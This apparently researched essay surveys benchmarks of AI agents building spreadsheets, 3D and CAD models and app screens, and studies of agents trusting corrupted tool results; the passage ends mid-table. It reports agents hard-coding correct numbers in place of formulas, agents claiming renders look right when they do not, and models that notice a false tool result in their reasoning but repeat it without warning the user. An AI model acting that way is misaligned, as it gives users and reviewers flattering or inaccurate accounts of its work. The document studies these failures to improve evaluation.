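- **GUI agents** are finished products with a graphical interface, such as Claude's website and ChatGPT for Excel. The researchers wrote a program to operate them, because these products offer no other way in.
- **CODE agents** are OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which build the workbook by writing and running programs.
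- **API agents** are models running in a harness that the researchers built themselves, so that every model worked under the same conditions.

A language model scored each workbook out of 100, with separate criteria for accuracy, formulas and format. Its verdicts matched 92% of 408 expert judgments.

On easy tasks, which do not require deep knowledge of finance, Claude Code scored highest, with 92.4 points. On medium-hard tasks, which a recent graduate could not do without help from an experienced modeller, Codex scored highest, with 72.6. Yen and colleagues report that every agent did notably worse on harder tasks, but the gap of about 20 points here is between two different agents. Because the scores give partial credit, a workbook with 72.6 points might have an error that makes it useless, or it might need only better formatting and a few clearer formulas.

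Some models appeared in more than one group, so the researchers could compare different harnesses with the same model. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did substantially better in their developers' products than in the researchers' own harness. Yen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the quality of the harness, but they could not inspect the commercial harnesses to find out why. Claude for Excel and ChatGPT for Excel, although made for spreadsheets, produced worse workbooks than Claude's general website, with more inconsistent font colours and missing units.

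### Right numbers without the working

One MBABench task required a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows. Claude's website filled the output columns with numbers it had calculated outside Excel. The numbers were correct, but no formula connected them to the inputs. The judge failed the workbook because hard-coding "completely obscures the logic and makes the model unauditable". Yen and colleagues found that ChatGPT Pro and the two Excel products also hard-coded values, which were typically correct.

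People who receive a financial model usually want to change it. A manager may want to see, for example, what happens if sales grow by 5% a year instead of 2%. If the result is hard-coded, changing the growth rate will have no effect, and the manager could conclude that growth makes no difference.

A workbook with formulas can also be right only by accident. In another task, the agent had to add up four quarters to get a company's earnings over the last twelve months. It chose a range that was off by one quarter, but the quarterly figures were so similar that the answer came out as expected.

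Suppose a company earns 50, 52, 49, 51 and 50 in five consecutive quarters. The latest four add up to 202. A formula that starts one quarter too early also gives 202, because the quarter it wrongly includes and the one it leaves out are both 50. If the company then revises the latest quarter to 60, the correct total rises to 212, but the faulty formula still gives 202.

Comparing results with an answer key catches neither fault. Let g be the calculation that the task requires, f the one that the workbook actually performs, and x₀ the original inputs. The comparison establishes only that

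f(x₀) = g(x₀).

If a language model types a result into a cell instead of a formula, the cell stays the same when the inputs change. The spreadsheet is then correct for the original inputs but wrong as soon as the correct answer changes. A tester can expose this fault by changing the inputs, recalculating and checking the result against the new correct answer.

### SpreadsheetBench and its successor

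The first *SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a form of this test. It took 912 questions from online Excel forums and tested the solutions on 2,729 spreadsheets, about three for each question. A solution that worked only for the numbers in one file would fail on the others.

Shortcut's *SpreadsheetBench Verified* (2025) reports that the best score on SpreadsheetBench rose from 20% to 68.9% in a year. Shortcut, which makes a spreadsheet agent, then worked with the benchmark's developers to select 400 tasks that people had checked. On those tasks, Sigurðarson reports 91.25% for GRID's agent, and GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* reports a slightly higher score for a competing product. GPT for Work counted 11 real misses and ran those tasks again. The agent succeeded in more than half of the new attempts on seven of them, so most of the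 misses were slips, such as a missing $ sign in a formula, on tasks it could do.

Most of the forum questions concern a single formula or a small edit. The successor, *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), has 321 larger business tasks, averaging 11.8 tabs per file and 593.5 cells to change per task. Finance experts built complete workbooks, largely from company reports, then removed sections for the agent to restore or planted errors for it to find. Two other experts independently solved each task to confirm that it had one correct answer.

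Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, 34.89%. The table shows its results on the three kinds of task that a program graded by comparing the agent's workbook with the experts' version.

| Task | Average cells to change | Required cells correct | Whole workbook correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in a template | 65.7 | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Complete a financial model | 1,164.5 | 89.7% | 34.0% |
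| Find and repair errors | 656.6 | 50.4% | 12.0% |

In the financial models, nearly 90% of the required cells were correct, but only about a third of the workbooks were entirely correct. The errors are a serious problem for the user because nothing marks them.

Repairing errors was hardest because the instructions did not say what was wrong or where. When the planted error was a hard-coded value, Opus got 39.5% of the affected cells right. Agents therefore have trouble finding hard-coded values in other people's workbooks and also tend to add them to their own. The most common causes of failure across the benchmark were inspecting too little of the workbook and changing the wrong cells. In one banking model, Opus wrote formulas that were correct by the textbook but referred to the wrong rows, and only 4.1% of the required cells were right.

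SpreadsheetBench 2 compares calculated values in a single version of each workbook, so a correct number typed in place of a formula should match. Its scores may therefore be too high for workbooks with this fault, the one that concerned Yen and colleagues most.

The results on harnesses also differ from MBABench. On 30 of the harder tasks, none of four commercial spreadsheet products beat the leading models running in the researchers' harness, and the best product, Claude for Excel, scored 15.4%. In a separate comparison on 50 tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5 completed 15.45% in the researchers' harness, 14.20% in Claude Code and 8.66% in each of two others. Anthropic designed Claude Code for its own models, which may be why it helped Claude in MBABench and gave GLM-5 no advantage. Both benchmarks suggest that an office should test the exact combination of model and product it plans to use.

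The SpreadsheetBench 2 results date from March 2026, and newer models would probably do better. Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* includes some newer models. Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 76.67% accuracy at $15.93 per test, about 14 times the cost of GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 70.77% at $1.14 per test. On the longer finance assignments in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, 42.5%.

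### How often people get spreadsheets wrong

An agent that would replace a person's work should be judged against people, who make many errors in spreadsheets. Panko combined 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone, and found errors in an average of 3.9% of cells. Errors compound along a chain of cells that each depend on the one before, as they do over an agent's steps. If each cell has an independent 3.9% chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 63% in a chain of 25 cells and 98% in a chain of 100. Even at 1% per cell, a chain of 100 cells has a 63% chance of containing an error.

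*Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000), an earlier review, covers experiments in which 51% of the spreadsheets contained an error, although most had only 25 to 50 cells. In one experiment, students with at least 250 hours of practice building spreadsheets had about the same error rate as beginners. In another, the median participant put the chance of having made an error at 10%, but 86% had made one.

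Spreadsheets in real use have errors too. Panko lists inspections of 85 working spreadsheets, most by commercial auditors, which found errors in 94%. The figure depends heavily on what counts as an error. Inspectors who reported only errors large enough to require more tax found them in 11% of 273 other spreadsheets. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) estimates that "show stopper" errors occur in only about 5% of spreadsheets.

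*A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* questions whether laboratory results apply to ordinary work, because no one had closely observed how people make errors on the job. The criticism of the 3.9% figure is fair, since most participants in the experiments were students working on invented problems. It applies less to the inspections, which examined files that organisations were using.

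The human figure of 3.9% and the 10.3% of required cells that Opus 4.6 got wrong in financial models measure different things. Panko counts an error once, in the cell where it starts, even if it makes other cells wrong. SpreadsheetBench 2 counts every required cell with a wrong value. If one faulty formula feeds 50 others, Panko would record one error and SpreadsheetBench 2 could record 51. An agent could therefore make fewer original errors than a person and still have the worse score.

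### Delegation and the need for an audit

Some software companies and commentators think spreadsheet work is ready to hand over to AI. Hale (2026), in *Microsoft is fuelling up Excel with lots more AI tools for finance*, presents the AI assistant in Excel as a "trusted analyst" colleague. Alderson, in *Could Excel agents unlock $1T in economic value?*, argues more convincingly that the spreadsheets businesses already depend on are "somewhere between appalling and mediocre", with no automated tests and no proper record of versions. An agent therefore does not have to be perfect to improve on them.

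Panko's figures support Alderson. They also show why others insist that a workbook must stay auditable, so that someone else can follow how it reaches each result. People and agents both make errors, so the office needs a way to find them later, and it cannot trace a number that has no formula behind it. Yen and colleagues set this standard for financial models, which several people review and revise.

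People have long hard-coded numbers in spreadsheets too. Panko cites a survey of an Australian mining company in which about 30% of the spreadsheets had a formula replaced with a number, usually by someone who had not realised that the cell contained a formula. Excel lets the owner of a sheet lock formula cells to prevent this, but a script can bypass both the lock and Excel's limits on what users type.

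The importance of an audit trail depends on how the workbook will be used. A correct number is enough if a manager only wants to know what the office spent on paper last month and will then delete the file. But if the office will reuse the workbook every month, a hard-coded total is a defect from the start. The office can still delegate this work, but its brief should require live formulas, and someone should test the file by changing a few inputs before accepting it.

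Anyone can check that =SUM(B2:B5) adds the four prices, but the formula does not show whether an invoice is missing. The three missing tenancies were an error of this kind. People are especially bad at noticing omissions, so agents that leave things out are a greater risk than their precision suggests.

### Putting agents and staff through the same test

Comparing benchmark scores with Panko's error rates can't settle the argument, because the people and the agents did different work under different rules. A direct trial would use a random sample of one office's ordinary requests, without favouring those on which AI had failed before. Experienced staff and agents would each do every task, and reviewers would grade the workbooks without knowing who had made them.

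Before looking at anyone's work, the reviewers would list what the answer should include. They would count each error once, where it starts, and would change the inputs several times and recalculate. If the agents' workbooks stayed correct after these changes as often as the staff's, the office could delegate such work to agents with no more checking than it gives its own employees. If they matched the staff's only on the original inputs, they would be suitable for single answers but not for models that other people will reuse.

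The sample would have to be larger than most of these benchmarks. If one group produces flawless workbooks 35% of the time and another 50%, a trial needs about 170 workbooks from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

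## Whether a model can judge the designs it makes

Design work is harder to check than a spreadsheet, where changing an input and recalculating will expose a hard-coded total. Much of a design's quality is visual, and a brief often has many good answers. An agent that makes a 3D model or an app screen usually looks at a picture of its work to decide whether to stop.

### What a design file contains

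A picture is a grid of coloured dots. A design file can produce a picture, but it also stores the separate parts and the rules that connect them, so someone can change one part later.

In Figma, a program for designing the screens of apps and websites, a design is made of *layers*, such as a text label, an icon or a frame that holds other layers. A *component* is a reusable master. If a designer rounds the corners of a master button, its copies in the file change too. *Auto layout* makes a frame fit its contents, so a button widens when its label is translated from "Pay" to the German "Jetzt bezahlen". If an agent has instead put the text and the rectangle at fixed positions, the longer label spills over the edge, even though the two buttons looked identical in English.

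Blender, a free program for 3D modelling and animation, stores a scene of objects, materials, lights and cameras. People normally edit the scene through windows and menus. *CLI-Anything* (2026), a project on command-line access to software, points out that Blender's Python interface exposes the same objects and settings. The project therefore has an agent build scenes by script, which Blender then renders.

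Engineers design mechanical parts in *computer-aided design* (CAD) programs such as Autodesk Fusion and FreeCAD. A CAD part has exact dimensions and a *feature history*, an ordered list of steps such as drawing a rectangle, thickening it into a plate and cutting two holes. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) explains that a change to an early step carries through to the later ones. An agent can produce the right final shape without a feature history, which is like entering a hard-coded value in a spreadsheet instead of a formula.

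### The connectors of April 2026

Figma began letting agents create and change its files through an MCP server in March 2026, according to *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026). On 28 April, Anthropic's *Claude for Creative Work* (2026) announced connectors to products from eight more suppliers. The connectors differ greatly in how much of each product they expose.

| Connector | What it gives the model |
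|---|---|
| Ableton (music production) | Official documentation |
| Splice (music samples) | A search of the catalogue |
| Affinity (graphics) | Batch image adjustments, layer renaming and file export |
| Adobe | More than 50 tools from Photoshop, Premiere and other programs |
| Resolume (live visuals) | Control of the software during a performance |
| SketchUp (3D modelling) | A starting model to refine in SketchUp |
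| Autodesk Fusion (CAD) | Creation and modification of 3D models |
| Blender | The Python interface and its documentation |

Ableton's connector lets Claude explain how to set up a synthesiser but not add a note to a song. By contrast, Blender's developers warn that Blender's connector runs whatever code the model writes, with nothing to stop that code from deleting a user's data or sending it elsewhere. They recommend running it in a virtual machine or on a computer with no sensitive files.

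A model with full access to a design can still overlook parts of it. In one of Blender's own examples, a model searched a classroom scene for objects that were too detailed for their size in the final picture. It correctly picked out a coat with 37,000 polygons, the small flat faces that make up a 3D surface. But it considered only the settings that affect the working view and missed another setting that doubles the coat's polygon count.

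### The render-and-revise loop

To make something in Blender or a CAD program, an agent writes a script and the harness runs it. The program then *renders* the result, meaning that it calculates a picture from a chosen camera position. The model examines the picture, changes the script and repeats the process until it is satisfied. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BlenderWorld*, write each round as

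aₜ = π(x, o₁, …, oₜ) and sₜ₊₁ = E(sₜ, aₜ),

where x is the brief, o an observation, π the agent and a its action. The state s is everything in the Blender file, and E is Blender's response to the action. The agent chooses its next action from the observations and never from s itself, so an error in the file that no observation reveals will survive every revision.

A render shows only what one camera can see. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to show two people inspecting a field of soybeans. They were visible from the camera it submitted but did not appear when the researchers rendered the scene from the side. In a scene by GPT-5.6 Sol, a person who should have been lying on a lawn floated above it, and a camera pointing straight down would not have shown the gap.

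BlenderWorld has 223 tasks, from product displays to scientific illustrations. To catch faults, another agent reopens each file and renders eight new views. A language model then judges the work against 2,651 yes-or-no criteria, inspecting the file itself for more than half of them. It also rates the overall visual quality. Astra had the best combined score, 79.9 out of 100, but met every criterion on only 42.2% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 came second with a score of 73.0, and met every criterion on 25.6% of the tasks.

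Models that viewed more images did not reliably score higher. Astra viewed an average of 15 images per task, while ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro viewed about 34 and scored 51.3. Different models may view images for different reasons, so this comparison can't show whether viewing more of them helps any one model.

Chen, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *VibePrevisBench*, made a better controlled comparison. They gave 11 models 242 tasks in which an agent builds a rough animated scene in Blender, of the kind film-makers use to plan shots. They ranked each agent's runs by the number of images it viewed and compared the top third with the bottom third, adjusting for task difficulty. In the top third, agents viewed 3.3 times as many images and scored 0.8 points higher.

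The agents' opinions of their own renders were not much use either. In 1,377 of 2,582 runs, the agent wrote that its render matched the reference or looked right. Those runs got camera angles, camera movements and events wrong as often as the other runs did. They did slightly better only on framing and the number of shots, which are easy to see at a glance.

The kind of mistake helps explain why. When the reference called for a camera near the ground, 66% of the shots came out at eye level, while shots that should have been at eye level went wrong only 9% of the time. The agents tended to replace an unusual request with the usual choice. An eye-level shot looks normal, so a model that checks only whether the picture looks right will find nothing to correct. It has to check whether the camera is as low as the brief requires, so Chen and colleagues recommend comparing renders with the brief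 item by item.

### A bracket with its holes 2 mm out

Even a careful look at the right item may not be enough to judge a mechanical part. Suppose a workshop needs a bracket with a 120 mm wide back plate that fits over two 6 mm bolts on a machine. The bolts are 80 mm apart, so the plate needs two 6.5 mm holes with their centres 80 mm apart. An agent writes the plate in CadQuery, a Python library for CAD, and puts the holes 22 mm from the ends instead of 20.

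In a render where the plate is 600 pixels wide, each hole is 10 pixels too close to the middle. Both holes are round, level and the same distance from the ends. Nothing in the picture marks where they should have been, so the bracket looks right. The last three lines of this script measure it instead:

```python
import cadquery as cq

width, inset = 120, 22
plate = (cq.Workplane("XY").box(width, 60, 6)
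         .faces(">Z").workplane()
         .pushPoints([(-width/2 + inset, 0), (width/2 - inset, 0)])
         .hole(6.5))

circles = plate.faces(">Z").edges("%CIRCLE").vals()
x = sorted(c.Center().x for c in circles)
print(round(x[1] - x[0], 2))
```

The script prints 76.0, so each hole is 2 mm out of place. The bolts have only 0.25 mm to spare on each side, so the bracket will not fit.

The measurement is useful only because the 80 mm figure comes from the brief. If the agent instead checked that the holes were 22 mm from the ends, the distance in its own script, the faulty bracket would pass.

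Changing the inset to 20 brings the distance between the holes to 80 mm but leaves a second fault. If someone later widens the plate to 140 mm, the holes will move to 100 mm apart, because the script places them relative to the ends of the plate when their spacing should depend on the bolts. A tester can find this fault by changing the width, running the script and measuring the distance again.

### What measurement finds in CAD models

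Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera (2026) ran this kind of test on 300 parts in *CADEngBench*. In one part, a model had tied a circle of bolt holes to the outer radius of a flange, the rim that bolts to another part. The program worked at every size they tried, but at the smallest radius the simulated stress was 3.43 megapascals, compared with 1.15 in the reference design.

Eight models each wrote a program for every part. Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 ran and produced a valid closed solid, one whose surfaces enclose a volume without gaps. Only 432 of those solids also had the right dimensions and features and passed basic manufacturing checks, such as having walls at least 1 mm thick. The other 58.1% of the valid solids failed at least one stated requirement.

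Simulation revealed further faults. Singh and colleagues used *finite element analysis*, which divides a part into many small pieces and calculates how each responds to a load. The solver failed in only 5 of 1,809 attempts. In 554 others it finished, but the part broke an engineering limit or behaved differently from the reference. A simulation that finishes is therefore weak evidence that a part is strong enough.

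These models were of an earlier generation, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each had a single attempt with no chance to render and revise. The results describe an older model's first draft. Chen and colleagues, who work at the CAD company gNucleus AI, tested newer models as complete agents in September 2026. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* has 100 tasks in FreeCAD, and every answer must be an editable file with a feature history. The score for most tasks is

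r = 2gs / (g + s),

where g measures how closely the solid matches a reference and s falls by 0.1 for each required dimension that is wrong or that the checker cannot find, on parts with ten or more. If either is zero, so is r.

| Task | Leading agent | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Build a part from a description | Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.5% |
| Build a part, then a changed version | GPT-6 Astra | 44.4% |
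| Rebuild a part from an engineering drawing | Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.7% |

Opus 5.5 also had the highest overall score, 61.0%. Its result on drawings is much higher than the 62.6% Opus 5 scored in the same harness. But across all 13 combinations of model and harness, 30% of attempts scored zero, and on five of the tasks that required a changed version, every agent failed.

Singh and colleagues gave their models a working part to edit, whereas the agents in the table had to build the first version themselves and were scored on both versions. That may be why Singh and colleagues found editing much easier than building from scratch, which seems to contradict the table. Even then, editing was easy only in simple cases. Models succeeded in 247 of 248 edits to parts made by adding one separate body, but in fewer than half when the part's history involved joins, cuts or several bodies.

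Two parts from *Parametric CAD Bench v3* show why a test needs both g and s. On a trussed plate with 86 required dimensions, Opus 5.5 got 12 wrong or left them in a form the checker couldn't measure, so it scored zero. That score is severe when the other 74 dimensions were right, though one wrong dimension can make a part useless. Fable 5.1 got all 44 required dimensions of a connector right, but its solid matched the reference poorly, with a g of 0.265. A check of dimensions alone would have passed it. A low g can also be misleading, because g depends partly on how a model divides up its surfaces, so two identical shapes can receive different scores.

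*BenchCAD* (2026) similarly found that models often recognised the general type of a part but missed local details. *ReliCAD* (2026) argues that part of the problem is that CAD agents mostly check whether a program runs, renders or looks consistent. It proposes validating each design with the CAD *kernel*, the component that calculates exact geometry. The bracket's three lines of measurement do this on a small scale.

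### Designing screens in Figma

An app screen has no single correct layout to compare a design with. An earlier test, *CANVAS* (2025), avoided this problem by asking models to copy or modify existing screens. Huang and colleagues wanted original designs, so they gave agents a product brief, brand colours, images and basic buttons, but no layout. Their 84 tasks require 783 screens in total.

Professional designers compared the results in pairs without knowing which models had made them. Claude Opus 5.5 won 78.0% of its comparisons and GPT-6 Astra won 68.3%. Three language models also scored every design against 22 criteria, using screenshots and the file's structure.

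Astra scored slightly higher than Opus on layout, 87.5% to 86.6%, but much lower on file quality, 69.9% to 86.4%. Opus gave its layers sensible names, built reusable components and used auto layout. The GPT models mostly put each item at a fixed position, as in the German button example. Most of this difference isn't visible in the pictures.

Every agent had instructions to take screenshots of all its screens and fix visible problems. Even so, 70% of the designs had too much empty space, 65% had misalignment or uneven spacing, and 55% had overlapping items. In 68%, the data or the interface logic was inconsistent, as when a progress bar did not match its number. These percentages are approximate because language models made the judgments.

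How far to trust such judges depends on what they are asked to look for. When they gave each design one general score, their preferences matched the designers' in 65.6% of comparisons, against about 50% expected by chance. With the 22 detailed criteria, agreement rose to 76.6%. Two of the judging models had also produced designs in the comparison, which could have biased the scores, but the designers also ranked Opus first. The improvement supports the advice from the Blender tests, since a model judges a design better with a precise list than with a general impression.

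Training may help too. Huang and colleagues planted faults in Figma pages and had Claude Opus 5 find and repair them without being given a list. They then trained a small model, Qwen3.8-9B, on 1,485 records of these repairs. Designers preferred its work to the untrained version's in 90 of 100 comparisons. This is good evidence that the training improved a weak model's designs, but it doesn't show whether similar training would help the strongest models. In *FigmaTrace*, Deshpande, Fujinuma and colleagues (2026) blame much of models' weakness in creative work on a shortage of records of how skilled people design. They turned more than 200 hours of video of designers at work into training examples.

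### Finding the right icon

Design programs fill their screens with small, unlabelled icons, and an agent without a suitable connector has to tell them apart. The screenshots in *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025), an earlier test of whether models can find controls, came from people with at least five years' experience of each program. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) widened the range to 100 professional applications. For each of 500 screenshots, a model receives an instruction and has to give a point inside the right control.

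Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 82.4% of the targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on 82.0%. Across the models tested, icons made up 38.0% of the targets but 57.3% of the failures. Text labels were the easiest targets, which suggests that the models mainly struggle to know what an icon does. A connector avoids this difficulty because its tools have names.

### Checks for software and judgments for designers

Software can measure a dimension, test whether a solid is closed, calculate the *clearance* between two parts (the gap that keeps them from touching) and simulate a load. In an interface, it can detect overlapping layers or check whether a progress bar's length matches its number. These checks always give the same answer for the same design, and an agent can run them after each revision.

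Someone still has to supply the right requirement. A simulation can show how the bracket responds to a force of 200 newtons, but a person who knows the workshop may realise that people will lean on the bracket. Singh and colleagues had to assign loads themselves because the original files didn't record how anyone would use the parts.

Other questions have no agreed measurement. A designer has to decide whether the most important item on a screen is the most prominent, or whether the workshop needs a bracket at all. People also quickly notice some faults that can't be found by checking dimensions, such as the finger-like paws on a lion cub made by one agent in *BlenderWorld*.

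Autodesk's *Bringing Fusion onto Claude for Creative Work* (2026) says that a design fit for manufacture needs precision and engineering expertise, and that Fusion provides both. That is true of the geometry, since if an agent asks for a hole 22 mm from the end of a part, Fusion will cut it exactly there.

### Expert tools for novices

Adobe (2026), in announcing its connector, argues for opening professional tools to people who have never learned them. A student or small business owner can describe a result without knowing which tools to use or in what order. This is reasonable for a social media post, because the user can see whether the post is good enough and a poor one does little harm.

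In *Adobe for Creativity in Claude*, Toback (2026) tested the connector at Duke University on a photograph of two basketball players. Claude removed the background correctly, but when it tried to give the players a gold tint and a blue backdrop, it produced a solid blue rectangle. Toback concluded that people who already have Photoshop would gain nothing from the connector. This was one person's test of a new product, and later versions may work better.

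A novice would reject a blue rectangle, though. The stronger objection concerns designs like the bracket, which look convincing in the picture but have a hidden fault. An engineer would think to measure the distance between the holes, but a novice may not know that it matters and can rely only on the picture and the agent's assurance. In the Blender tests, agents that said their work looked right got the camera angle wrong about as often as the others.

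Anthropic aims its announcement mainly at professionals and says Claude "can't replace taste or imagination". Professionals can use a connector for jobs such as renaming hundreds of layers, and they can check the work quickly because they know what the result should be.

The case for novices using a model to design parts is therefore good when faults are easy to see and have minor consequences, but poor when someone will depend on a part whose faults are hidden. Automatic measurement could let novices safely do more if the requirements come from a reliable source, such as the machine maker's drawing of the bolts.

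### Testing whether novices can tell

The dispute depends on whether novices can tell a sound design from one that only looks sound, and none of these benchmarks tested that. To test this, researchers could show novices and experienced engineers the same set of agent-made brackets, half of them with hidden faults, and ask which they would accept. Some of the novices would also get an automatic report comparing each measurement with the brief.

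Counting the faulty brackets that people reject is not enough, because someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Psychologists use a measure that corrects for this:

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of faulty designs a person rejects, F is the share of sound designs the same person rejects, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. A person who rejects 60% of the faulty brackets and 40% of the sound ones has a d′ of about 0.5. Rejecting 90% and 10% gives about 2.6, and rejecting both kinds equally often gives zero.

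If the report helped the novices perform nearly as well as the engineers, novices could safely commission simple parts from an agent. Otherwise, an engineer would still have to approve each part. App screens would need a different test, such as asking customers to place an order with a working version of each design and counting how many succeed.

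## Whether a tool's result makes the answer true

An agent usually bases its answer on the results it gets from tools such as search engines, scripts or other models. Developers call such an answer *grounded*, meaning that it rests on evidence from outside the model. The value of that evidence depends on whether the result is correct and on what the model does when it isn't.

### Calculators, programs and Toolformer

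Arithmetic was the first good argument for tools. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) described a design from the company AI21 Labs in which a neural network called a *router* sends each request to a suitable module, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database. A general language model handles everything else.

Without a calculator, OpenAI's GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right but only 80.4% of three-digit additions and 9.3% of five-digit ones. AI21's system only had to extract the numbers and the operation from the question and pass them to a calculator. After training on single-digit sums alone, it scored 100% on additions of up to nine digits. Its errors in other tests came from giving a working calculator the wrong numbers or operation. When trained on sums written in digits and tested on sums written in words, it scored 15.6%.

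*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) applies the same division of labour to word problems. The model writes a short Python program, and Python calculates the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, OpenAI's Codex model solved 72.0% this way, compared with 65.6% by reasoning in words. When the researchers replaced one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits, the program method solved 61.2% and reasoning in words solved 23.1%.

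Python cannot fix a calculation that was set up wrongly. In one of their examples, a bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery. A model reasoning in words calculated 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. The arithmetic is correct, but the returned loaves should be added, which gives 74. Python would also have returned 62 if the program had subtracted them.

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues published *Toolformer* (2023) three months later. They trained a model on text that kept a tool call only if its result made the following words easier to predict by a set margin. They measured the improvement against the smaller of two prediction errors, one with no call and one with the call but not its result, so that the result itself had to help. The trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored 40.4% on a set of maths problems called ASDiv, compared with 14.8%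 with its tools switched off and 14.0% for GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger.

This filter tests whether a result helps predict text, not whether it is true. In one training example, a sentence gave the length of the Nile as 6,853 kilometres, and a question-answering tool returned the same figure, so the call passed. If both had given the same wrong length, the call would also have passed. If only the tool had been correct, the call might have failed, because the correct length would have made the wrong one in the sentence harder to predict.

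Some helpful results were irrelevant. For a web page headed "Catch this fast train to success!", a Wikipedia search returned the chart position of a song from 1971. This reduced the error by 0.92, more than the required margin of 0.5. Schick and colleagues suggest that a little of this noise could be useful because it makes the model less likely to rely on every result it gets.

### Fourteen models with corrupted tools

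Recent models still often follow false tool results. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (September 2026), Yang, Song and colleagues gave 14 models three tools and secretly altered what the tools returned.

The agents used web search to answer 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results so that a false answer fitted naturally into the text. Some versions used a plausible false answer, such as the former chancellor Olaf Scholz for a question about the German chancellor. Others used an unrelated answer, such as "11", or an invented name, such as "Teslan Fengrave".

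The second tool was a *sub-agent*, a separate model that summarized a document in five sentences. The researchers changed one main claim in each summary. For example, in a summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, they replaced "attention" with "convolution", a different technique.

With the code tool, the agents solved 300 arithmetic problems by running programs. The researchers multiplied or divided every printed number by

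r = 1 + p/100,

with p between 1 and 100 for the plausible errors, and reversed the sign in half of the problems. With p at 5, a correct result of 200 could become 210, 190.48 or the negative of either.

The *adoption rate* is the share of runs with false tool results in which the agent's final answer repeats the false content. The *override rate* is the adoption rate on questions that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives averages over the 14 models for plausible false content.

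| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Agents adopted less plausible answers from search less often, but still took up invented answers 36.9% of the time and unrelated ones 12.6%. No model resisted false results from all three tools. Muse Glimmer-30B adopted only 4.9% of the false numbers from code but 67.7% of the plausible false answers from search.

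Many of the 14 models are small or inexpensive, so the team also gave 90 of the search questions to four stronger ones: Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. Their adoption rates ranged from 48.9% to 59.3%, and their override rates from 33.3% to 40.0%. Each model had one attempt per question, so the margins of error on the override rates exceed ten points. Newer versions have since appeared, but the results make it unlikely that only weak models have this problem.

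### When deferring to the tool is right

A high adoption rate is not in itself a sign of bad judgment, because people give models tools so that the models will use the results. Suppose a model working alone is right with probability m and a tool is right with probability t, independently. If they disagree and one of them is right, the chance that it is the tool is

P = t(1 − m) / [t(1 − m) + m(1 − t)].

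If m is 55%, about the average for the search questions, and the search tool is right 98% of the time, P is 98% and the model should follow the tool. But if the model is right 99.9% of the time on one kind of question, P falls to about 5%, and the model should keep its own answer or look for more evidence.

The agents had no warning that their tools were faulty, so following them was often reasonable. The override rate is better evidence of poor judgment because it leaves out questions for which the model had no better answer. But even a model that correctly remembers the German chancellor cannot tell from memory alone whether someone else has since taken office.

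That excuse does not apply to facts that never change. Without a tool, all 14 models named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results. The override rate was 53.9% on questions with permanent answers, only slightly lower than the 56.1% on questions whose answers change quickly.

The override rate can also include lucky guesses. In a follow-up with four-option multiple-choice questions about long documents, false reports from a sub-agent had an override rate of 91.9%. Without the reports, the models scored 40.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. Many of the overridden answers were therefore probably guesses, which are weaker evidence than a report from reading the document.

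Arithmetic gives a cleaner test, since the models could solve most of the problems themselves. They adopted 56.3% of the false numbers that had the right sign and 14.7% of those with the wrong sign, so they rejected many obvious errors. The prompt told them to use the code tool, which may have encouraged them to defer to it. Six of the models repeated the false number 40.2% of the time when it came from the tool, but only 1.8% of the time when it came from the user's message. The two set-ups differed in other ways, including whether the model had a tool at all, but the gap is too large for weak arithmetic to explain.

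Researchers disagree about whether stronger models judge tools better. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) gave agents a graph neural network, a model that classifies items partly by the links between them. The agents adopted its output almost automatically, and the stronger ones did so more often, even though they had better alternatives. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted less of the false content, but this did not hold for every tool.

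### Doubts that never reach the user

Some models detect the problem and repeat the false result anyway. In the supplies example, a script would return 210, the model would add the four prices in its reasoning and get 200, and its final answer would still be 210.

Yang and colleagues could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. When the smaller model adopted a false number from code, its reasoning mentioned a conflict 87.9% of the time and the correct value 73.0% of the time. For the larger model, the figures were 96.0% and 64.2%. The smaller model warned the user in none of its 355 final answers, and the larger model in 12 of 173.

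Conflicts appeared much less often in the reasoning of two GPT models, but OpenAI releases only summaries of that reasoning, which may omit them. Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content from search or code included a warning. Most of those warnings came from Muse, and without it the figure is 1.5%.

The team also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of three models just after a code result arrived. The classifier separated correct results from altered ones almost perfectly. The models' internal activity therefore contained the information needed to treat the two differently, and the failure came later, when the models wrote the answer.

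### What reduced adoption

The cheapest remedy is an extra instruction. The researchers tried three with six models and measured how often each model adopted plausible false content.

| Added instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare results with what you know | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
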